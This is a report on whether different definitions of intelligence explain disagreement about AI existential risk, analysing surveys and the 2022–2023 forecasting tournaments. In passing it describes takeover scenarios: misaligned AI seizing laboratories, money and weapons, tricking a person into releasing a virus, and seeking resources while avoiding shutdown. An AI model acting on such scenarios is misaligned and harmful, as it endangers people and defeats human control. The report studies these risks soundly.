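# Do different definitions of intelligence explain different estimates of AI risk?

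## What the dispute is about and how it can be tested

An estimate of AI risk is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. People in the field often call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, says 99.99%. Elon Musk says about 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The same week, the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, puts the chance of extinction within the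 next decade above 10%.

People who work together on the problem disagree nearly as much. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The 59 answers in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) range from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. One commenter complained that the guest list favoured people with similar views, which, if true, makes the range more striking.

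People may estimate AI risk differently because they mean different things by "intelligence". If one person pictures superintelligence as a superb problem-solving program and another pictures something that gets whatever it wants, they are answering different questions when asked how dangerous it is. Such a disagreement is definitional, meaning that it would disappear if both sides used the disputed word in the same sense. A substantive disagreement, about facts, causes, forecasts or values, would remain. A glossary would therefore remove much of the spread in estimates if the spread is mostly definitional, but would only make the disagreement easier to see if it is mostly substantive.

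### What people mean by intelligence

There are many definitions of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter extracted the common features of well-known definitions of human intelligence and turned them into a mathematical measure for any kind of machine. IQ was unsuitable because it ranks a person against other people, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. In words, their definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a sentence that also appears in their paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Legg and Hutter also examined more than 70 other definitions.

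Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and treats skill as the output. If two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get similar amounts of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. On this view, a developer can produce skill through unlimited practice, so a system could beat human experts at many jobs and still have little intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but questions whether the broad, everyday notion reduces to it.

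The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, as AI that greatly exceeds humans cognitively in virtually all domains. This report uses his definition unless a source gives its own, as several do. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), defines it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports two senses, outdoing the brightest human minds in every domain and, more strongly, outdoing all of humanity combined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks, and each study sets its own threshold for it.

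Power is a separate idea from intelligence, though people conflate the two in conversation. The blog essay *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) separates what intelligence is from how it relates to power, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case against alarm on power. Chollet and LeCun each argue in their own way that no general capacity called intelligence exists, an objection the essay calls a red herring. Following Chalmers, it holds that machines need only some capacity that amplifies itself and increases other useful capacities too.

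### Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers borrows a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two senses, the disagreement is resolved.

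Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and their dispute arises wholly from that. If it arises partly from that and partly from something else, it is partly verbal. His test, the method of elimination, lets people check without first having to work out what anyone means:

1. Ban the suspect word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree in substance. It must be part of the original quarrel, so that settling it either way would settle the original the same way.
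3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they find none, it was about the word.

If people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they may have nothing left to disagree about. People arguing over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer would still disagree about what he did, even if they stopped using the word "murderer".

When the parties define intelligence differently, they can test the dispute more quickly by replacing the word with numbered terms, such as intelligence₁ for Legg and Hutter's sense and intelligence₂ for Chollet's, and asking whether they disagree about either. Someone may object that the real question is which of the two *is* intelligence. Chalmers replies that once people agree on everything else about the two, the remaining question is about how to use the word, and nothing about the world depends on the answer.

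The test may fail for some words because they express ideas so basic that no other vocabulary can state the dispute. Banning them would make a real disagreement look empty. Chalmers thinks such words are rare, and "intelligence" does not seem to be one of them, since his 2010 paper had already restated the argument for runaway AI progress without it, using two placeholder capacities. G is a capacity, such as programming ability, whose growth brings proportionate growth in the ability to build systems with more G. H is a capacity people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. If humans can build systems with more G than they have, and H rises with G, then both explode unless something intervenes. A critic can deny any of these premises on factual grounds without discussing intelligence.

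Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. The same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between two people and a substantive one between two others. Settling whether the AI risk debate as a whole is verbal therefore takes evidence about what particular groups disagree on, as well as analysis.

### The test at work on one sentence

Suppose a worried forecaster asserts that AI will become superintelligent and therefore dangerous, and an unworried one denies it. Ban "superintelligent", "intelligent" and "smart". Ban "dangerous" too, since it is hardly clearer. The worried forecaster's view then comes out as something like this:

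1. This century, developers will build AI systems that outperform human experts at nearly all cognitive work.
2. Those systems will plan and act over long periods towards goals of their own.
3. Developers will fail to make those goals match what they intended.
4. Their cognitive advantage will let the systems gain control of laboratories, money and weapons against human resistance.
5. Governments and companies will not stop this in time, and everyone will die.

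The unworried forecaster might accept all five claims and have denied the original sentence only because he uses "intelligent" in Chollet's sense and thinks these systems will owe their skill to extensive practice. In that case, the two forecasters expect the same future and their dispute was verbal. He might instead accept the first claim but reject the fourth, because he doubts that cleverness is enough to take over a laboratory or an army. Agreeing on a definition would not resolve that disagreement. The dispute could also be partly verbal, if he both uses the word differently and rejects some of the claims.

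Definitions can also change which claim people disagree about without changing how much their risk estimates differ. Legg and Hutter's definition already includes part of claim 4, because a system that cannot get its way when people resist is less able to achieve goals. Someone who doubts that AI will gain power will therefore call superintelligence unlikely under this definition, but likely and mostly harmless under Bostrom's. To use invented numbers, they might put the probability of superintelligence at 1% under Legg and Hutter's definition, and the probability that it would then cause a catastrophe at 50%. Under Bostrom's definition, they might put these at 50% and 1%. Their estimate of the total risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is 0.5% in both cases.

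Estimates that begin "if superintelligence arrives" are therefore unreliable when nobody has defined the term. This doubter's conditional estimate jumps from 1% to 50% when the definition changes, though he has not changed his mind about anything. The problem affects estimates of human extinction by 2100 much less, because the question does not mention superintelligence. Confusion about "intelligence" can still distort the reasoning behind the answer, but it cannot change the meaning of the question.

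People disagree about what counts as "doom". Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on it. Even identical figures can refer to different outcomes. NDTV, in *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026), reports two estimates of 10%. The one from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is for the death of all humans, potentially within a decade. The other, from more than 270 experts, is for over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years if no further safeguards arrive. Different meanings of "doom" may explain a good part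 of the confusion that people blame on "intelligence".

### The rival explanations

People could disagree in substance about each of the five claims above, which concern timelines (when AI will reach a given level), agency (whether it will pursue goals of its own or stay a tool), alignment difficulty (how hard it is to make a system pursue what its developers intend), the step from cognitive ability to power, and society's response. Moderate differences on each claim can produce a large difference in the overall probability. To invent numbers again, a person who gives each claim an 80% chance, given the ones before it, ends up at 33%, while a person who gives each 30% ends up at about 0.24%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even if both people define every word the same way.

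Amadori and colleagues find much the same divisions in experts' public statements. One camp thinks the first country or company to build superintelligence will dominate all the others. Another thinks humanity will lose control of it and probably die out. These two camps largely agree on how fast AI will advance and what an uncontrolled system could do, but they disagree about whether anyone will learn to control one in time. That is a disagreement about how difficult alignment is, and shared definitions would not resolve it. A third camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning economics or geopolitics. Most of its members expect slower progress, but the paper also places essays by Amodei and by OpenAI's Sam Altman there, and both men predict very fast progress, so timelines alone cannot define the camp. Amadori and colleagues sorted the experts based on their own reading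 of quotations, and they admit that many experts hedge between camps.

Among the summit attendees, timelines also explain less of the variation in risk estimates than one might expect. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which in a linear model accounts for about 6% of the variance. This doesn't show that timelines matter little in general, because half of these respondents put the year by which AGI is as likely as not between 2031 and 2036, and a group that mostly agrees about dates provides only weak evidence about the effect of disagreeing about them.

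Agency matters more to some AI risks than to others. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) separate misuse, where people use AI for harmful purposes, from misalignment, where the system itself pursues something its developers did not want. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool can worry a great deal about misuse and very little about misalignment.

*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Scripps News, September 2026) openly raised the question of how intelligence would lead to power by asking how software could kill everyone. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, found it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, thought the attempt would more likely fail, because the sequence, the temperature and the order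 of assembly all have to be right. They disagree about laboratories and people, and would still disagree if neither used the word "smart".

Society's response is the easiest of the five to overlook because forecasters often don't state what they assume about it. A reader of Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, pointed out that some forecasters with low estimates probably assume that governments will ban or curb the technology. These forecasters may think unregulated AI is as dangerous as pessimists do. Their low estimates then reflect confidence that governments will act, so it is a mistake to cite them as a reason not to regulate.

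### Two ways to measure a gap

Whether a change of wording narrows a disagreement depends on how one measures the gap. Estimates of 10% and 0.1% differ by 9.9 percentage points, or by a factor of 100. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in these invented figures.

| Outcome in the question (invented figures) | Worried group | Unworried group | Gap in points | Gap as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
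| Existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 |
| Human extinction only | 4% | 0.02% | 3.98 | 200 |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 20% | 1% | 19 | 20 |

When the question is narrowed from catastrophe to extinction, the gap between two risk estimates can shrink by more than half in percentage points and yet double as a ratio. Anyone who claims that careful wording narrows or widens the gap therefore needs to specify which measure they are using.

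Neither measure is correct for every purpose. Points hide differences among small probabilities, so 0.1% and 0.001% look almost identical, though one is a hundred times the other. Ratios show those differences, but they can exaggerate them when nobody can tell such small numbers apart, and they give no usable result if someone answers zero. Amadori and colleagues list LeCun at 0%, a figure they take from Wikipedia, but Axios gives only his comparison with nuclear war. The ratio between his estimate and anyone else's is therefore either infinite or unknown, depending on which source one trusts. How people use the number also matters. Another of Hanania's readers argued that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, because in either case the sensible aim is to cut the risk by several orders of magnitude.

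### What different kinds of evidence can show

The most direct test is to give people the same definition of a word and see how much their estimates still differ, since that word's meaning cannot explain any remaining difference. But it matters which word the researchers define. The summit organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. That gave the questions about dates a common meaning, but the question about risk did not mention AGI, and respondents interpreted its key term, "disempowerment", in their own ways. So the range of answers, from 5% to 95%, does not show that people still disagree about risk as much when they share a definition. Even a survey that defined the key term in the risk question would need a comparison group that answered without the definition, to show whether the definition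 changed the size of the gap.

Researchers can also vary the wording of a question and see how the answers change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. According to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, the expected arrival of human-level performance had moved 13 to 48 years closer since the previous survey, depending on the phrasing. Wording clearly affects forecasts, but to explain the disagreement, it has to affect the worried and the unworried differently. If a new phrasing raises both groups' estimates by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change.

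The last kind of evidence is the reasons people give for their estimates. A researcher can sort these by whether they concern the meaning of a word, when the system will arrive, how it will behave or something else. The researcher can also look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's estimate. Of the three methods, only this one can show why estimates still differ once people use the same definitions. But it depends on people knowing why they hold their beliefs. Hinton, whose own estimate Axios gives as 10% to 20%, says that all such numbers are gut feelings. If he is right, people thought of some of their stated reasons after they had chosen a number.

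## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its successors

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people to estimate the chance of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts on topics such as foreign elections or the price of gold. The other 89 were experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI.

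The organisers tried to make sure that people meant the same thing by the same terms. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the team spent about six months on definitions. Earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from people finding AI annoying to AI killing everyone, which made them very hard to compare. In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people live on but have permanently lost control. The extinction question names "artificial intelligence" as the cause but doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so different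 definitions of those terms could not have changed the question's meaning.

Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words.

Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because nobody will know the answers for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already named slow feedback as a reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions were. The organisers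 also awarded prizes for good written arguments. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead everyone to agree on good predictions, but few people changed their minds.

### How large the gap was

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts below. The gaps are simple arithmetic on them.

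| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in points | Gap as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |

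Even with identical wording, the experts thought AI was about eight times as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as the superforecasters did. The ratio is smaller for later dates, falling from 200 for 2030 to 8 for 2100, which suggests that the groups disagree partly about how soon AI will become dangerous.

The ratios for 2030 deserve little trust, though. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noticed that, in a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that this probably affected the tournament less, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far weaker effect could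 be larger than the difference between 0.0001% and 0.02%.

The medians also give a rough idea of where the two groups disagree. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the chance that an AI catastrophe, if it happens, kills nearly everyone. This is 25% for the experts (3% divided by 12%) and about 18% for the superforecasters. Because these figures are close, most of the disagreement is about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. This is a little surprising, because one team thought the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Teams pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and to uncontacted tribes. The argument may well be right, but it explains little of the gap between the groups.

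Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. No definition of "intelligence" would make someone more afraid of nuclear war, so some of the gap over AI probably comes from a broader difference in how fragile people think the world is. But both groups put the risk of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything.

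### Letting Nick Bostrom decide what counts as AGI

The risk questions avoided the word AGI, but the organisers also asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. In her post on timelines, Hadshar reports medians of 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% for superforecasters, and 9%, 46% and 87% for AI experts, only five of whom answered. The medians for the 12 to 15 experts from all fields who answered were 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

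The question doesn't state Bostrom's standard for AGI, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and what Bostrom would count as AGI. Two people could expect the same machines in 2050 and still give different answers because one thinks Bostrom's standard is stricter.

Changes in the forecasts during the tournament lend the objection some support. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a fuller copy of the same post, reports that over the months of discussion the spread of answers to the Bostrom question fell by 42% among superforecasters but more than tripled among AI experts. On a second question, about the date of "advanced AI", the experts' spread rose by only 35%. That question had four stated criteria: passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answering questions across many fields, solving interview-level programming problems and learning a particular Atari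 game quickly. There were so few experts that one person changing their mind could produce this difference, but it is also what one would expect if discussion had brought out different ideas of AGI.

The question did at least set everyone the same test, and a guess about Bostrom's judgement is less open to personal interpretation than the word "AGI" alone. The groups' forecasts also differed under the explicit criteria for advanced AI, at 2046 for AI experts and 2060 for superforecasters, so they would probably have disagreed about timelines even if Bostrom had published a checklist. The objection doesn't apply to the eightfold gap in risk, because the extinction question didn't include the term "AGI".

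### What remains once AGI is assumed

If the groups disagreed about risk only because they disagreed about when AGI would arrive, they should agree once they assume that it has arrived. The organisers asked about risk under that assumption in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, in which respondents were not paid for accuracy. The survey did not mention Bostrom, and defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI transforms the world as profoundly as that would.

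Assuming AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. Without that assumption, the survey's respondents had given median forecasts of 0.225% and 2% in the tournament. The gap grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5, while the ratio fell from about 9 to 6. It takes about 3.2 doublings to get from 0.225% to 2%, and 2.6 to get from 1% to 6%, so by this measure roughly four-fifths of the gap remained.

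This comparison may be misleading because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction if AGI arises, without saying that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from all causes were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts from all fields. The match may be a coincidence, but some respondents may have read the question literally and given their estimate for extinction from all causes. In that case, the assumption that AGI arises explains less of the increase from 0.225% to 1% than it seems to.

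The follow-up survey used a second condition, transformative AI, defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. Participants estimated the chance of each event by 2070, and the chance of extinction by 2100 if that event happened.

| Event by 2070 | Its chance: superforecasters | Its chance: AI experts | Ratio | Extinction if it happens: superforecasters | Extinction if it happens: AI experts | Ratio |
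|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 13% | 20% | 1.5 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Transformative AI | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

Multiplying the two ratios in each row gives about 9 for AGI and 12 for transformative AI, not far from the ratio of 9 in the original forecasts. These figures are rough, because medians don't multiply exactly and only 23 experts answered. But the two definitions divide the disagreement differently. With AGI, most of it is about how dangerous the technology would be, while with transformative AI, slightly more than half is about whether the technology will arrive at all. Timelines therefore look much more important in the second row than in the first. The same thing happened with the doubter in the previous section, whose conditional estimate jumped when the definition changed while his total stayed the same.

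The gap between the two groups also depends on the deadline for extinction. When the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate from 1% to 3%, while experts went only from 6% to 7%. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell from 6 to 2.3. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AGI would cause extinction is therefore about how soon it would.

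### A label that may have changed the answers

Some answers in the same survey contradict each other. The organisers asked about transformative AI by 2070, and also asked directly whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% by 2100. By their definition this is the same event with thirty more years to happen, so its probability cannot be lower. Yet the median AI expert gave 15% for transformative AI by 2070 and 5% for the growth by 2100. Superforecasters gave 3.8% and 3%, a much smaller inconsistency.

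The experts seem to have responded to the phrase "transformative AI" as well as to the definition printed with it. They were 1.7 times as confident as the superforecasters without the phrase and almost four times as confident with it. Wording can explain a disagreement only if it affects the worried and the unworried differently, and here it did. Haste or the order of the questions could also account for the result, and 23 people is a small group. Still, the result suggests that people may not use a definition when it appears beside a familiar term.

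It also weakens one of the tournament's better-known contrasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that economic growth produced some of the strongest disagreement outside the risk questions. According to Karger, AI experts gave a 25% chance of such a year by 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The comparable figure in Hadshar's tables comes from five AI experts. When 23 AI experts answered the same question after the tournament, their median was 5%.

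### What the forecasters argued about

Hadshar finds that the written arguments centre on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Teams also argued about whether AI systems would have any reason to attack, whether developers could align them, and whether people would hand them control of critical systems. These are largely the rival explanations set out in the previous section. Karger warns that the summary depends on the judgement of the research assistants who read millions of words to produce it.

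Two passages suggest different pictures of intelligence. One team wrote that designing a new pathogen would take a lot of laboratory work and "significant knowledge generation - which is separate from intelligence". Another described an AI that redesigns itself until it is superintelligent and "perfectly capable of designing all kinds of ways to exterminate us". The first passage implies that a highly intelligent system could still lack the knowledge to build a weapon, while the second implies that such knowledge comes with intelligence.

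If both teams stopped using the word "intelligence", they could ask whether an AI that outthinks every biologist would still need years of experiments, and whether people would notice and stop it. They would probably still disagree, because the first team doubted that anyone "of any intelligence" could build and deploy such a weapon, especially if the targets didn't cooperate. Their different uses of the word make this harder to see, but they disagree about how much the need for experiments and human resistance would limit an AI.

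### Forecasts that can already be checked

The experts and superforecasters often made similar forecasts of what AI would do in the next few years. Karger's team also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found very little difference between their median forecasts on short-range questions. The two main groups did disagree on some questions. AI experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, while superforecasters expected this by 2050. The experts forecast that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost about $65 million, and the superforecasters forecast about $35 million.

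*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the tournament's organisers, reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. It suggests that people look for evidence confirming their views more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by events, which could explain this pattern. Another possible explanation is that AI progress over the next two years may be a poor guide to what happens by the end of the century. Karger made this point in the interview, comparing the problem to asking why countries will grow rich when economists still argue about why they did in the past.

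By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Overall, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on the AI questions, though neither group did well on them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

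| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of every long-range risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that superforecasters worry less about AI because they underestimate it, since more accurate participants should then have been more worried. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Someone could have foreseen the Olympiad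 result and still scored badly on hydrogen. For now, the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of AI risk.

The next batch of questions, including the one about Bostrom and AGI, resolves in 2030. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced plans to track a panel of experts' predictions of AI progress over time. Repeated forecasts from both experts and superforecasters could show how much of their disagreement about risk comes from different timelines. If superforecasters came to expect AGI as soon as experts do but still thought catastrophe several times less likely, timelines could not explain the remaining gap.

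### Who took part and how well they listened

The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that specialists willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more easily persuaded that AI could kill everyone.

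This is a good reason not to quote 3% as the view of AI experts in general. It matters less for explaining why these particular people disagreed, since they all answered the same questions. It could still matter if members of one community share an understanding of terms like "transformative AI" that outsiders lack, which would fit the contradictory answers about growth. But the main extinction question contained no such term, and the gap appeared there too.

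The harder objection is that people may have barely engaged with each other, in which case differences in meaning could have gone unnoticed for months. In comments on the announcement, one participant reported waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then. Another doubted that people could work through such complicated arguments in written comments posted at different times. Teams were large and mostly anonymous, and one participant wondered whether team loyalty had made people stubborn.

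Hadshar's figures weakly suggest that the gap was smaller among participants who understood each other better. Among the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24% and superforecasters put it at 0.088%, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 8. But that group included only five experts. People with middling views may also find it easier to predict others' forecasts, in which case the smaller gap would reflect their moderate views rather than better understanding. In the institute's next study, an adversarial collaboration in 2023, a much smaller group discussed only AI, and for far longer, partly to test whether limited engagement explained the disagreement.

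## The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to argue about it for eight weeks. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly work out what evidence would change their minds. The institute announced the results in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. Their peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

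Eleven of the participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven, whom the organisers called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended or approved them, and the organisers expected each to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

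Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe was defined as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. As in the tournament, the definition did not mention intelligence and did not cover a future in which AI takes control but most people survive.

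The median sceptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The gap therefore shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the ratio from 250 to about 167. Much of this narrowing had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of that definition, which lowered the estimate without necessarily implying a better future.

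Such small changes are not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had also run studies together, whereas the forecasters mostly exchanged arguments.

### Did the groups understand each other?

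Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

1. The participants had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things from AI by 2030.
3. They expected different things from AI in the longer term.
4. They saw the world differently in ways that went beyond AI.

Different definitions of "intelligence" are not on the list. They could matter under the first explanation, though, because people who use a word in different senses are likely to misunderstand each other.

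The organisers gave participants plenty of opportunity to clear up misunderstandings. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a call with a member of the other group. On these calls, the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls. The sceptics also had a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from organisations such as DeepMind.

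At the end, everyone named the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' version of the sceptics' case closely matched what the sceptics wrote: extinction requires many things to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and people can probably keep the technology under control. The sceptics summarised the concerned case about as well. They listed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, developers' incentives to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help an AI achieve almost any goal.

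Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence against the first explanation. It is weaker evidence about definitions, because someone can accurately repeat an argument about superintelligence while picturing a different kind of machine. But if the groups had mostly been using words differently, weeks of summarising each other's views should have revealed that, and their estimates should have converged more than they did. A few participants complained that the other group misunderstood them, but most were satisfied with their opponents.

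### Agreement about powerful AI

The study's most direct evidence about definitions comes from a survey on long-term outcomes. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as having arrived when more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it had. The median sceptic thought its arrival by 2100 was 90% likely, and the median concerned participant 88%.

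Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic answered 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said never. Some participants did not consider this displacement necessarily bad.

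The two groups shared a definition of powerful AI and nearly agreed on whether it would arrive this century, but they were still 405 years apart on when AI would be in charge. Different definitions of powerful AI cannot explain that gap. Without the shared definition, the sceptics might have said that superintelligence was centuries away, and the concerned participants might have wrongly concluded that the sceptics were underestimating AI progress. Most of the sceptics expected machines to outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

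The agreement may be less complete than it looks. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2095 would both give a high probability that it arrives by 2100, but if it arrives in 2095, there is little time for a catastrophe before 2100. James, a sceptic (all names are aliases), said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question covered the next few centuries. He thought it would take time to build the most advanced systems, more time for them to become misaligned, and a long time for them to kill everyone.

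The definition also sets a threshold well below superintelligence. An AI that outperforms people in 96% of domains might still depend on them for the rest. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the groups' main disagreements was about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains.

### Why the sceptics expected humans to stay in charge

Rosenberg and colleagues read the sceptics' written reasoning and interviewed three of them to find out why they thought powerful AI would take so long to displace humans. The sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as they thought had happened with self-driving cars. On this view, an AI could do more than 95% of cognitive work and still be unable to run things alone.

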